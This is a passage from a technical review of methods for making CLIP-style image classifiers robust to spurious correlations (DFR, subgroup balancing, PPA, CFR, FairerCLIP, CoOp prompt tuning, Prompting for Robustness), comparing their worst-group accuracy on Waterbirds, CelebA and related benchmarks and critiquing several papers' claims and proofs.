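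They then varied the ratio of rare-group to common-group images from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant and the classes balanced. They compared last-layer retraining with a network trained by ERM on all the data, including the part that retraining would hold out. Retraining gave a clear gain over that network only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. When the held-out data were less balanced, the worst group's accuracy fell.

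The usual benchmark proportions led to the same conclusion. On each of the four datasets, retraining on a held-out sample without balancing either matched ERM within one standard deviation or did worse. Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, behaved much like ResNet-50 on the two image datasets.

Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to how the comparison was set up. On CelebA and the text dataset CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by upsampling during the original training, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse as training goes on. Retraining the last layer then recovered the lost accuracy. On Waterbirds, they had retrained the last layer on half of the validation set, where waterbirds on land make up 11% of the images, compared with 1.2% in the training set.

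On CelebA, a network trained with extra weight on the rarer class had very poor worst-group accuracy, but retraining its last layer on class-balanced data raised that accuracy to match the best class-balanced ERM network. The network's features must already have contained the information that its original last layer failed to use.

Hill and colleagues also cite correlations, averaging about 0.93 on Waterbirds and 0.75 on CelebA, between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and retraining. They report one coefficient for each held-out ratio, so each coefficient appears to compare results across different balances in the original training data. If so, the correlations show that better balance in the first stage also helps the retrained classifier, but they are weak evidence about the effect of balancing the held-out data. The direct comparisons between balanced and unbalanced held-out sets are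 stronger evidence about that effect.

With frozen CLIP embeddings, no first stage trains the features on the task's data. Retraining the last layer on an equally skewed sample would only refit the ordinary probe on fewer images, so any benefit has to come from better balance or a better training procedure.

The two sets of experiments conflict on how to balance the groups. Hill and colleagues found that subsampling consistently beat upsampling with true group labels and a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA. Zhang and Ré found the opposite on CelebA with inferred groups and CLIP embeddings. The advantage of subsampling in fine-tuned networks may therefore not carry over to CLIP.

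Exact balance is not always best either. On MultiNLI, one of the text datasets, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. This weakens Hill and colleagues' suggestion that retraining methods without group labels probably can't outperform DFR, since such a method could by chance train on group proportions that work better than equal ones.

Le and colleagues (2024) object that last-layer retraining may not be sufficient, contrary to the title of the original DFR paper. Reweighting can't help if the features lack the information needed to recognise the class in every group. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they have no substantial theoretical reason to expect ERM to learn the necessary features alongside the spurious ones. CLIP's embeddings contain enough information for Waterbirds, but perhaps not for the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS.

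### When group proportions matter

Group labels cost money, so it would help to know in advance whether balancing an attribute will have any effect. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose that the effect depends on how far the attribute separates the embeddings of images in the same class.

They measure separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose that, within each class, the distance between the embeddings for the two values of an attribute is at most ε. Then for two classifiers on the same embeddings, one with accuracy A′ and the other with accuracy A″,

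|A′_a − A″_a| ≤ 2ε + |A′ − A″|

where the subscript a means accuracy on images with attribute value a, and every accuracy is the mean over the two classes. The reason is that a classifier sees only the embedding. If the two values of the attribute give nearly the same embeddings within a class, the classifier must be about equally accurate on both. Its accuracy on either one is within ε of its overall accuracy, and comparing two classifiers doubles the allowance. With ε = 0.05 and equal overall accuracy, changing the training proportions can move accuracy on either value by at most 10 points. At ε = 0.5 or more, the bound rules nothing out.

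In practice the bound is hard to use, because estimating the distance between distributions in hundreds of dimensions takes a huge number of images. Alloula and colleagues instead estimate the distance for each coordinate separately and take the mean. This estimate can be far too low, because two sets of embeddings can overlap heavily in every coordinate and still be easy for a classifier to separate by combining coordinates. It is better used as a rough score for ranking attributes.

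To test the ranking, they trained models on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, then refitted the last layer on sets of fixed size in which the share of one attribute value ranged from 0 to 100%. The table gives the average gain in a subgroup's accuracy, in percentage points, as its share rises from 0 to 100%, estimated from a straight-line fit.

| Data | Attribute | Last layer only | Whole network |
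|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or lateral view | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Gender | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Skin images | Source dataset | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Skin images | Sex | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Online comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Attributes with greater separation generally had larger effects, but when only the last layer was retrained, even the extremes differed by no more than two points. How common a subgroup was in the original training data did not significantly predict its gain in any of the three datasets.

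Alloula and colleagues also tried to show that separation causes the effect by adding a term to the X-ray model's training loss that pulls the subgroups' embeddings together. The average effect of changing the proportions fell from 1.0 point to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. A less accurate model might respond less to its training data for other reasons, so this result is at most weak evidence that separation is the cause.

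The test closest to CLIP used CheXagent, a medical model whose X-ray encoder was trained on images and text with SigLIP's method, which is similar to CLIP's. Alloula and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on 16,000 chest X-ray embeddings, varying the subgroup proportions. The embeddings differed most by view and scanner type, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. Balancing the data by view or scanner raised mean subgroup accuracy by two to three points, but balancing by gender or race had little effect. Results were similar for a second X-ray encoder trained on images alone. A hospital with a limited budget might therefore do better to collect a mix of views than equal numbers of men and women, provided it has checked accuracy for both sexes.

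These small effects are consistent with the large gains from balancing Waterbirds or CelebA. Alloula and colleagues varied the share of an attribute across all classes, whereas DFR balances each combination of class and attribute, which removes the correlation between them. Discarding land pictures from Waterbirds at random until there were as many as water pictures would balance only the backgrounds. About 20 waterbirds on land would remain, and a classifier that used only the background would still be right on 92% of the images.

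## Later methods that train without group labels

Contrastive adapting and DFR with inferred groups both start by guessing which training images are the exceptions. Three later methods for CLIP differ in how they make this guess and in what they train afterwards. Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA) and contrastive feature recalibration (CFR) look for images that a first classifier gets wrong, while FairerCLIP uses CLIP to predict the spurious attribute.

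### Project-Probe-Aggregate

PPA needs frozen image embeddings, class labels and class embeddings. It begins with a classifier that is meant to fail on the rare groups. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the class embeddings, and multiply each image embedding x by

Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

The result, Πx, is perpendicular to every class embedding. A linear classifier trained on Πx can't use the directions that zero-shot classification relies on, so it can use only the information that remains, including the background.

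*Project-Probe-Aggregate* supports this with a result for linear regression. If γ is the weight on the background when all the bird features are available, and γ′ is its weight after the projection removes some of them, then

γ′ = γ + (r_s · r_o) / (r_s · r_s)

Here r_s is the background feature and r_o is what the removed features contributed to the prediction, each after subtracting the part that the other remaining features can predict. The background gains weight if r_s and r_o are positively correlated. Suppose one coordinate encodes the bird and another the background, each as ±1, and they agree on 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. With both coordinates, the regression puts a weight of 1 on the bird and 0 on the background. Without the bird coordinate, the background's weight rises to (4,555 − 240)/4,795 = 0.90.

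The result assumes that the projection leaves the background feature unchanged. In CLIP, the class embedding of "waterbird" may point partly towards water. If so, the projection also removes some background information. The projection removes only two of ResNet-50's 1,024 dimensions, and the others may still distinguish the birds.

This first classifier trains with a correction for class size. Without one, it would predict landbirds too often, because they make up 77% of the training set, and many of its errors would be waterbirds, whatever the background.

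Within each class, the images that it misclassifies become the inferred minority group and the rest become the majority group, so two classes give four inferred groups. PPA then trains a new linear probe on the original embeddings to predict the inferred group instead of the class. For ResNet-50, this probe has 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 weights. During training, the loss adds τ ln β_g to the score of group g, where β_g is the group's share of the training set and τ is a tuning parameter close to 1.

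For groups of 56 and 3,498 images among 4,795, with τ = 1, the added terms are

ln(56/4,795) = −4.45

ln(3,498/4,795) = −0.32

The probe has to score the smaller group 4.13 higher than the larger one to make them equally likely for a training image. PPA drops the added terms at test time, but the probe still gives the smaller group this higher score. The difference multiplies the odds of the smaller group against the larger by e^4.13 = 62.5, the ratio of their sizes, so the probe treats the groups as equally common. At τ = 1.2, the value chosen for Waterbirds, the factor is 143.

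The correction resembles repeating each image of the smaller group 62 times. Once an image has a large margin, adding a constant to the score has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the image's weight. Like reweighting, the correction would not change the maximum-margin direction if training continued indefinitely, but PPA trains for at most 100 epochs.

Finally, PPA adds the weight vectors of the two groups in each class, which gives an ordinary linear classifier with one vector per class. The paper calls this "weight-space ensembling". Both vectors come from the same trained probe, and the zero-shot weights only initialize it, so this step does not interpolate with the zero-shot model.

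*Project-Probe-Aggregate* claims that this classifier minimises the average error over groups, but the proof contains a mistake. The best rule divides each group's probability by its share and adds the resulting ratios within each class. PPA adds the scores, which are logarithms, so it multiplies the ratios instead. Suppose the ratios for an image are proportional to 8 for a waterbird on land, 0.1 for a waterbird on water, 2 for a landbird on land and 1 for a landbird on water. Adding them favours "waterbird" by 8.1 to 3, but multiplying them favours "landbird" by 2 to 0.8. The two rules agree if the evidence about the bird is independent of the evidence about the background, so the claim holds in that case but not in general.

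### PPA's results and the accuracy of its groups

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets for PPA.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, zero-shot | ResNet-50, PPA | ViT-L/14, zero-shot | ViT-L/14, PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 54.2% | 84.3% (88.3%) | 26.5% | 87.2% (94.6%) |
| CelebA | 55.0% | 91.1% (92.1%) | 27.0% | 90.4% (91.0%) |
| MetaShift | 86.2% | 90.8% (94.7%) | 93.2% | 94.8% (96.8%) |
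| Living-17 | 38.0% | 65.0% (92.5%) | 48.0% | 85.0% (98.1%) |

With CLIP's ResNet-101, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, PPA scored between 83.5% and 84.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds. Its gains on MetaShift are less certain. With ResNet-50, the two MetaShift percentages match 59 and 56 correct answers on the 65 test images of cats outdoors, so the improvement is probably three images. On Living-17, which has no spurious attribute, Zhang and Ré's ordinary ResNet-50 adapter scored 70.7%, which was better than PPA.

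To see how much the inferred groups matter, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* compares three sources of groups on ResNet-50 embeddings, all with the size correction:

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of a classifier without the projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Errors of a classifier with the projection | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| True group labels | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

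The projection raised PPA's worst-group accuracy by 21 points on CelebA but by less than three on the other two datasets. The size correction had a larger effect. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% on Waterbirds and 29.4% on CelebA.

True group labels add at most 2.5 points, although the inferred groups are far from exact. On Waterbirds, the projected classifier found 80.4% of the worst group, or 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Only 44.3% of the images in the inferred minority group belonged there, so it contained about 100 images. Zero-shot errors included 46.4% of the worst group, with a precision of 15.6%. Just Train Twice (JTT), an earlier method, retrains with extra weight on the images an ERM model misclassifies. Those errors included 78.6% of the worst group with a precision of 24.1%, so the projection's main benefit over JTT is fewer false positives.

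Some of those false alarms may do little harm. The first classifier may mistake a waterbird on a dark pond for a bird on land, but giving that image more weight could still teach the probe to ignore the background. Random mistakes seem tolerable too, since worst-group accuracy stayed high when up to 10% of the images had random group labels.

PPA is more fragile when the first classifier makes few errors. If it misclassified only five waterbirds, the probe would have to learn that group from five images, and the correction would multiply the group's odds by about 700 relative to a group of 3,498. With no errors, the group would be empty and the correction would require the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The method also needs a text encoder that represents the class names well. The paper gives the example of X-rays, where CLIP may not have learned the disease.

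For most datasets, PPA used group labels in the validation set to choose τ and when to stop training. Fixing τ at 1 lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 84.3% to 82.7%, but the stopping point still depended on group labels. BAR, a set of photographs of six actions that usually take place in particular settings, has no validation set, so PPA used the model from the final epoch. Its worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 was 76.8%, compared with 74.4% for zero-shot classification and 54.9% for an ordinary probe. With ViT-L/14, PPA reached 91.5%, zero-shot classification 81.7% and the probe 89.0%. PPA can therefore work without validation group labels, but on BAR it beat the better alternative by only about 2.5 points with either encoder.

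### Contrastive feature recalibration

You and colleagues retrain the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, the projection that produces the embedding, and freeze everything before it. They first tune this layer by ERM. The training images that the tuned model still misclassifies form the calibration set, and CFR then trains the projection as follows:

1. Take an image from the calibration set as the anchor.
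2. Draw 16 positives at random from the images of its class that the tuned model classified correctly, and add an estimate of the class centre.
3. Draw 16 negatives from the other classes, at random or from those nearest to the anchor.
4. Use a contrastive loss to move the anchor towards the positives and the class centre and away from the negatives.
5. On a batch from the whole training set, raise the cosine similarity between images of the same class and lower it between images of different classes.

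The class centre c is a running average. If m is the mean output for the sampled positives, each update replaces c with (1 − γ)c + γm, where γ sets how quickly the centre moves. The positives include only correctly classified images, so that misplaced outputs don't shift the centre.

CFR's contrastive loss has the same form as in contrastive adapting, but CFR trains the encoder's own last layer instead of adding a network after it. It therefore needs access to the inside of the encoder. In the Vision Transformer that You and colleagues used, this layer turns 1,024 values into 768, which takes about 786,000 weights, four times as many as the contrastive adapter for ViT-L/14 has.

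CFR also leaves out the cross-entropy loss against the class embeddings. Contrastive adapting needs this loss to keep its outputs matched to the text, but CFR may not need it because it starts from CLIP's own projection and uses a very low learning rate of 0.00001.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The Vision Transformer is ViT-L/14@336px, a version of ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on larger images. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays with two classes, illness and no illness. Its groups combine class, race and gender.

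| Dataset | ResNet-50, zero-shot | ResNet-50, CFR | ViT, zero-shot | ViT, CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 44.9% (90.8%) | 76.9% (77.6%) | 54.4% (93.5%) | 88.2% (96.8%) |
| CelebA | 65.8% (80.7%) | 73.7% (81.1%) | 70.6% (85.0%) | 84.8% (87.8%) |
| MetaShift | 79.5% (91.7%) | 81.5% (89.5%) | 89.3% (97.1%) | 93.7% (95.5%) |
| CheXpert | 0.0% (80.4%) | 54.4% (62.8%) | 0.0% (90.0%) | 64.1% (73.5%) |

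CFR works much better with the Vision Transformer than with ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, it improved both worst-group and average accuracy with the Vision Transformer, but with ResNet-50 it raised errors from 92 to 224 per 1,000 images. The CheXpert gain probably has more to do with class imbalance than with race or gender. About 90% of the test images show illness, so zero-shot CLIP with the Vision Transformer does about as well as calling every patient ill.

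You et al. also tested DFR with true group labels. It reached 89.7% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA with the Vision Transformer, only slightly ahead of CFR. With ResNet-50, CFR was ahead on Waterbirds (76.9% against 73.2%) but behind on CelebA (73.7% against 82.2%).

The ResNet-50 result on Waterbirds may be slightly too high. You et al. tried nine combinations of 8, 16 or 32 positives and negatives. The chosen combination, 16 of each, scored 76.9% on the test set, while the other eight scored between 72.4% and 73.8%. There is no obvious reason for this gap, so about three points of the result could be luck.

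They do not report how many images in the calibration set come from rare groups. The set can also be very small. With the Vision Transformer, ERM tuning gave an average accuracy of 97.6% on Waterbirds. At that rate, the model would misclassify about 115 of the 4,795 training images, and probably fewer because it trained on them, which is less than one batch of 128 anchors. You et al. added step 5 because training on a small calibration set could cause overfitting. Removing it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 7.3 points with ResNet-50 and 1.2 with the Vision Transformer. But step 5 treats all images of a class alike, so it can't make up for rare images missing from the calibration set. CFR, like PPA, used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to determine when to stop training.

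### FairerCLIP

*FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) uses zero-shot CLIP to predict the spurious attribute instead of looking for misclassified images. For example, it can compare each image with prompts that name a land or water background. It then transforms the image and text embeddings so that the outputs depend on the class but not on the predicted attribute.

The transformations are functions of the form

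f(x) = Σ_i θ_i k(x_i, x)

where x_i are the training embeddings, θ_i are learned coefficients and k is a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 with distance. Such functions belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A linear probe adds up weighted coordinates, whereas f adds up weighted similarities to training examples, which allows curved boundaries between classes.

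Let Z_I and Z_T be the transformed image and text embeddings, Y the class and S the spurious attribute. FairerCLIP maximises

D(Z_I, Y) − τ_I D(Z_I, S) + D(Z_T, Y) − τ_T D(Z_T, S) + τ_z D(Z_I, Z_T)

where D measures statistical dependence. The first and third terms preserve information about the class, the second and fourth penalise information about the attribute, and the last keeps images and texts aligned. The three τ parameters set the balance.

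For a task with two classes, the output is a single number. If the attribute also has two values, D(Z_I, S) is proportional to the squared difference between the average outputs for those values. Dehdashtian and colleagues write that D is zero only if the output is independent of the attribute, but in this case D is zero whenever the two averages are equal, which is a weaker condition than independence.

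The penalty also conflicts with accurate classification when class and background are correlated. A perfect classifier that outputs +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds would average 0.70 on the Waterbirds training images with water backgrounds and −0.97 on those with land backgrounds. It could eliminate this difference only by making errors. That may be why worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell as the penalty's weight increased.

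FairerCLIP's training alternates between the image function and the text function. With either one fixed, the best choice of the other is the solution of an eigenvalue problem, so training doesn't use gradient descent. An approximation with 3,000 random features for Waterbirds and 8,000 for CelebA keeps the computation small, and for two classes the image function has one coefficient per random feature. FairerCLIP trained in 32 seconds on Waterbirds and 222 seconds on CelebA, compared with 157 and 2,437 seconds for a linear probe on the same machine.

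FairerCLIP can use true or predicted class labels. With predicted labels, it starts from zero-shot predictions and updates them after each round. It doesn't update the predicted attribute, because the transformed embeddings contain less and less information about it. On CelebA, updating the class predictions raised worst-group accuracy from 81.1% to 86.1%.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Both versions of FairerCLIP use the predicted attribute, so neither needs group labels for training.

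| Encoder | Dataset | Zero-shot | FairerCLIP, predicted classes | FairerCLIP, true classes | Contrastive adapter, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 39.6% (77.3%) | 74.8% (81.4%) | 75.4% (84.3%) | 82.5% (88.2%) |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 75.9% (82.3%) | 80.4% (84.7%) | 81.5% (85.0%) | 88.4% (90.8%) |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 45.3% (84.4%) | 78.1% (85.1%) | 86.0% (92.2%) | 85.3% (94.5%) |
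| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 72.8% (87.6%) | 86.1% (88.0%) | 85.2% (87.8%) | 83.9% (90.4%) |

FairerCLIP does about as well as contrastive adapters on the worst group with ViT-L/14, but it is seven points behind on both datasets with ResNet-50. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the ResNet-50 embeddings. These were less related to the type of bird than the ViT-L/14 embeddings (0.142 against 0.185) and more related to the background (0.382 against 0.239), as measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a standard measure of dependence.

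That may make the task harder, but it doesn't explain why FairerCLIP trails other methods on the same encoder. PPA reached 84.3% with a linear classifier on ResNet-50 embeddings, so the embeddings contain enough information about the birds to do better. FairerCLIP failed to use some of it, perhaps because a stronger background signal worsens the conflict between its objectives.

The contrastive-adapter results also suggest that the method replicates, since all four appear to come from new runs and are within two points of the original worst-group accuracies. The much lower ResNet-50 results from the rerun by You and colleagues now seem more likely to be due to that rerun's settings. CFR's advantage over contrastive adapters with ResNet-50 depends on those low results.

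FairerCLIP predicts the attribute directly, so it doesn't need the first classifier to make mistakes. However, the user must know what the attribute is, and CLIP must be able to recognise it. Dehdashtian and colleagues do not report how accurately the method predicted backgrounds on Waterbirds. In the Chicago Face Database, a set of 597 portraits, the task was to predict whether people had rated a face as attractive, and the attribute was sex. They found sex hard to predict there, but FairerCLIP still had a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy than contrastive adapters (21.8 against 53.7 points).

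Even the version with predicted classes used true class and attribute labels in the validation set to choose its settings, so "without labels" describes only the training set.

### Newer methods and several shortcuts at once

Later work reports higher accuracy on the same benchmarks. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) trains prompts and a small classifier on a frozen ViT-B/16 without group labels, and reports worst-group accuracies of 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is six points higher than PPA's with CLIP ViT-B/16. On MetaShift, however, it reports 82.2%, below even the 86.2% that zero-shot CLIP with ResNet-50 reached in PPA's tests.

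Nearly all tests of methods for frozen encoders use data with a single shortcut. When there are several, suppressing one can make a classifier rely more on another, which these benchmarks can't detect. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) finds that this also happens with frozen embeddings, even when a method is given the true spurious attributes.

In UrbanCars, a city car can have a country background, a country object beside it, or both. PPA would put all the misclassified city cars in one inferred group, whether the background or the object caused the error. If most of them had a country background, giving the group more weight would do little to stop the probe from relying on the object. FairerCLIP would need the user to name both attributes.

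*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* proposes a method that doesn't require anyone to name the biases. The models tested included CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3. The paper claims the best worst-group accuracy so far on a benchmark with several shortcuts, but only competitive results on data with one shortcut.

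## Learned prompts and their effect on the worst group

Most of the methods so far transform the image embeddings or replace the class embeddings with weights fitted to labelled images. Prompt learning keeps the image embeddings and the class names, and trains only the part of the prompt around the names. On skewed data, learned prompts can still perform as badly on the rare groups as linear probes do.

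### How CoOp trains a prompt

CLIP's text encoder receives a prompt as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. Context Optimization (CoOp), the standard method of prompt learning, replaces the vectors for "a photo of a" with trainable ones that need not correspond to any words. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, write the input for class k as

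t_k = [v_1, v_2, …, v_M, c_k]

Here c_k is the vector for the class name. The vectors v_1 to v_M start at random values and are the same for every class. The text encoder turns t_k into a class embedding w_k, which replaces the hand-written prompt's embedding in the softmax formula. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on labelled images and changes only v_1 to v_M.

Take an image with embedding u whose correct class gets probability p. Leaving aside the scaling of w to length 1, the gradient for the correct class embedding is

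∂loss/∂w = −(1 − p) u / τ

Each training step therefore pushes the correct class embedding towards the image embedding u and the other class embeddings away from it. The gradient reaches the trainable vectors by backpropagation through the text encoder. Because u encodes the background as well as the bird, and 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them, most waterbird images also push the "waterbird" embedding towards features of water. Under ERM, the 56 waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the weight in the loss, the same as when training a probe.

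A classifier trained through a learned prompt is linear in the image embedding, so a linear probe could make all the same mistakes. A prompt of six 512-number vectors has 3,072 parameters, more than the 2,048 weights of a two-class probe on ResNet-50 embeddings. The prompt is restricted because the same vectors precede both class names. A change that shifts both class embeddings equally has almost no effect on the decision, so training has to find vectors that alter the difference between them.

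Both encoders stay frozen, but the gradients still pass through the text encoder, so the user needs its weights and not just its output. The image encoder processes each image only once, while the text encoder has to run at every training step, on one prompt per class. Zhang and Ré note that these repeated passes can be expensive when a company offers the model only through a paid interface. After training, the user can store the class embeddings, and classification then takes the same computation as zero-shot classification.

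### Plain CoOp compared with zero-shot classification

Jiang and colleagues trained CoOp on three datasets without using group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Encoder | Dataset | Zero-shot | CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 40.0% (77.0%) | 49.1% (84.3%) |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 62.7% (73.5%) | 32.2% (95.3%) |
| ResNet-50 | MetaShift | 84.6% (95.1%) | 83.1% (94.1%) |
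| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 43.2% (84.0%) | 58.4% (90.8%) |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 82.9% (85.8%) | 23.9% (94.4%) |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaShift | 90.8% (96.2%) | 90.8% (96.6%) |

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy collapses as it did with linear probes, and the worst group after training must again be blond men. With ViT-L/14, CoOp classifies about 43 of the 180 blond men correctly. This is a loss of 59 points from the zero-shot baseline used here, but it would be a loss of only three points from the 27.0% zero-shot accuracy measured for the same encoder in the PPA tests.

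On Waterbirds, CoOp improved worst-group accuracy with both encoders. Jiang and colleagues write in their introduction that accuracy on both rare groups falls sharply after prompt tuning on this dataset, but worst-group accuracy does not fall in their own results. One of the rare groups could still have lost accuracy if it started well above the other. The change on MetaShift with ResNet-50 amounts to one image out of 65.

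Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024), in *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, found larger gains on Waterbirds. Training 16 vectors with ordinary ERM raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 64.6% with ResNet-50 and from 34.0% to 84.3% with ViT-L/14@336px. Part of the difference may come from the stopping rule. In their main comparison, they stop at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. If they did so here too, it would explain why average accuracy with ResNet-50 fell from 90.8% to 85.7%, which is odd for a method that minimises average loss.

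The same paper includes a rare comparison of prompts and linear probes under one training procedure. With 20% of the Waterbirds labels deliberately made wrong, both reached 70.4% worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50, and with 40% wrong they were still within two points of each other. The 70.4% is 62 points above Zhang and Ré's probe, which had correct labels, so the training recipe matters far more here than the choice between a prompt and a probe.

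### Naming the group in a hand-written prompt

A user who knows the spurious attribute can also name it in the prompt, without training anything. For Waterbirds this gives four prompts, such as "a waterbird on a land background", and the prediction is the class named in the best-matching prompt. If CLIP associates waterbirds with water, naming the background gives an image of a waterbird on land a prompt that matches both the bird and the background.

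In Zhang and Ré's experiments, learned prompts clearly helped the worst group on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and on CelebA with ViT-L/14, but not on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 or on CelebA with ResNet-50.

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, also found no reliable benefit. With a CLIP ViT-L model, prompts that named both the bird and the background lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 59.4% to 57.4%. The paper describes this method as predicting the class (bird) and the attribute (background) jointly. If it counted an answer as correct only when both were right, the 57.4% understates how often the model got the class right.

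They also tried prompts telling the model to ignore the attribute. This raised worst-group accuracy by two points on Waterbirds and nine on CelebA, although they describe the effect as insubstantial. Their CelebA task reverses the usual one, with gender as the class and hair colour as the spurious attribute. CLIP's text encoder only turns the whole sentence into a vector and cannot follow an instruction, so the gain on CelebA may be a chance effect of the wording.

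Another method uses the attribute's name to find its direction in the text embeddings, then removes that direction from the class embeddings. Jiang and colleagues tested a calibrated version of this projection. With ResNet-50, it raised worst-group accuracy well above the zero-shot baselines, to 74.0% on Waterbirds and 82.2% on CelebA. With ViT-L/14, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 68.8% but lowered it on CelebA from 82.9% to 76.1%. As with naming the group, whether editing the text alone helps depends on the encoder and the dataset.

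### Asking for the attribute instead of the class

Setlur and colleagues noticed that foundation models' accuracy varies much less across groups when they predict the spurious attribute than when they predict the class. CLIP classified the background as water or forest with at least 90.6% accuracy in every Waterbirds group. The table compares worst-group accuracies on four datasets, including two text tasks that use the Llama-2 language model for zero-shot prediction.

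| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (gender) | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, attribute | 90.6% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 92.4% |
| Zero-shot, class | 59.4% | 77.7% | 59.3% | 76.5% |
| ERM | 70.7% | 54.8% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Prompting for Robustness | 91.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| Group DRO, true group labels | 93.2% | 90.8% | 80.2% | 81.5% |

The paper concludes that zero-shot and few-shot foundation models are no better than ERM when there is a spurious correlation. Its zero-shot results support this only in part. Zero-shot classification outperformed ERM on two of the four datasets, including by 23 points on CelebA, and had a higher mean (68.2% against 63.6%). The few-shot evidence comes only from the text tasks. Giving the language model 128 labelled examples in its prompt improved average accuracy, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed on CivilComments and fell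 on MultiNLI.

To explain the contrast between class and attribute, they analyse a simplified form of contrastive pretraining in which each caption names either the class or the attribute. If the two nearly always occur together, the images captioned "waterbird" are almost the same as those captioned "water", and the loss gives both captions the same embedding. If the class is also harder to identify from the image than the attribute, the image encoder gives the attribute more weight. The resulting zero-shot classifier is nearly always right about the attribute but worse than chance about the class in the worst group.

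Real CLIP is far from this extreme. If the embeddings for bird and background were identical, both questions would always get the same answer. Every correct answer about the background of a waterbird on land would then be a wrong answer about the bird, so accuracy on the bird would be below 10%, but the measured minimum was 59.4%. The proof uses two-dimensional embeddings, whereas ViT-L/14's have 768 dimensions, which leaves room to distinguish a waterbird from water. The proof's simplified model may still explain why the bird and background embeddings overlap.

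The phrase "double-edged sword", which appears only in the paper's title, presumably means that prompting for the class gives a classifier that depends on the spurious attribute, while prompting for the attribute gives the labels needed to correct it. Setlur and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same information to attack a model.

Their method, Prompting for Robustness, does not train a prompt. It has two steps:

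1. Use a text description of the attribute to predict its value for every labelled training example, which divides the data into inferred groups.
2. Train a linear classifier on fixed features to minimise the loss of the worst inferred group, as Group DRO does with true groups.

On the two image datasets, it comes within three points of Group DRO with true labels. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than it appears. It bounds worst-group error using the error Group DRO would have and the foundation model's overall error in predicting the attribute. But in a rare inferred group, as with DFR's, the share of misassigned images can be much larger than that overall error. If CLIP recognised the background for 90.6% of waterbirds on land and 90.6% of those on water, about two thirds of the images in the inferred group of waterbirds on land would really show waterbirds on water. The proof replaces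 that share with the overall error, which is less than 10%.

The approach can also create group labels where none are available. Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images and text, look for chest drains in 2,400 X-rays. Drains treat pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. On features from the medical model MedCLIP, an ERM classifier scored 51.8% on the worst group and 76.1% on average. Prompting for Robustness raised the worst group to 68.6% without lowering the average. Both training and evaluation used GPT-4V's labels, and there were no public annotations to check them against.

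### Debiased Prompt Tuning

Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to a learned prompt. Their method, Debiased Prompt Tuning (DPT), first has CLIP predict the attribute from prompts such as "a photo of a bird on water". They compared this with two other ways of inferring groups. The table gives each method's accuracy at predicting the attribute in the group where it did worst.

| Source of the attribute | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
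|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.1% | 95.8% | 72.0% | 97.1% |
| K-means clusters | 57.1% | 95.5% | 17.9% | 62.4% |
| Errors of an ERM model | 5.4% | 12.9% | 16.1% | 16.5% |

Clusters of ResNet-50 embeddings follow gender on CelebA almost as well as CLIP's predictions do. This supports the explanation that contrastive adapters work on CelebA because their initial clusters separate men from women. On Waterbirds, CLIP's zero-shot predictions are much better than the alternatives but still far from exact. They are 19 points below the result of Setlur and colleagues, who used differently worded prompts and also a ViT-L model.

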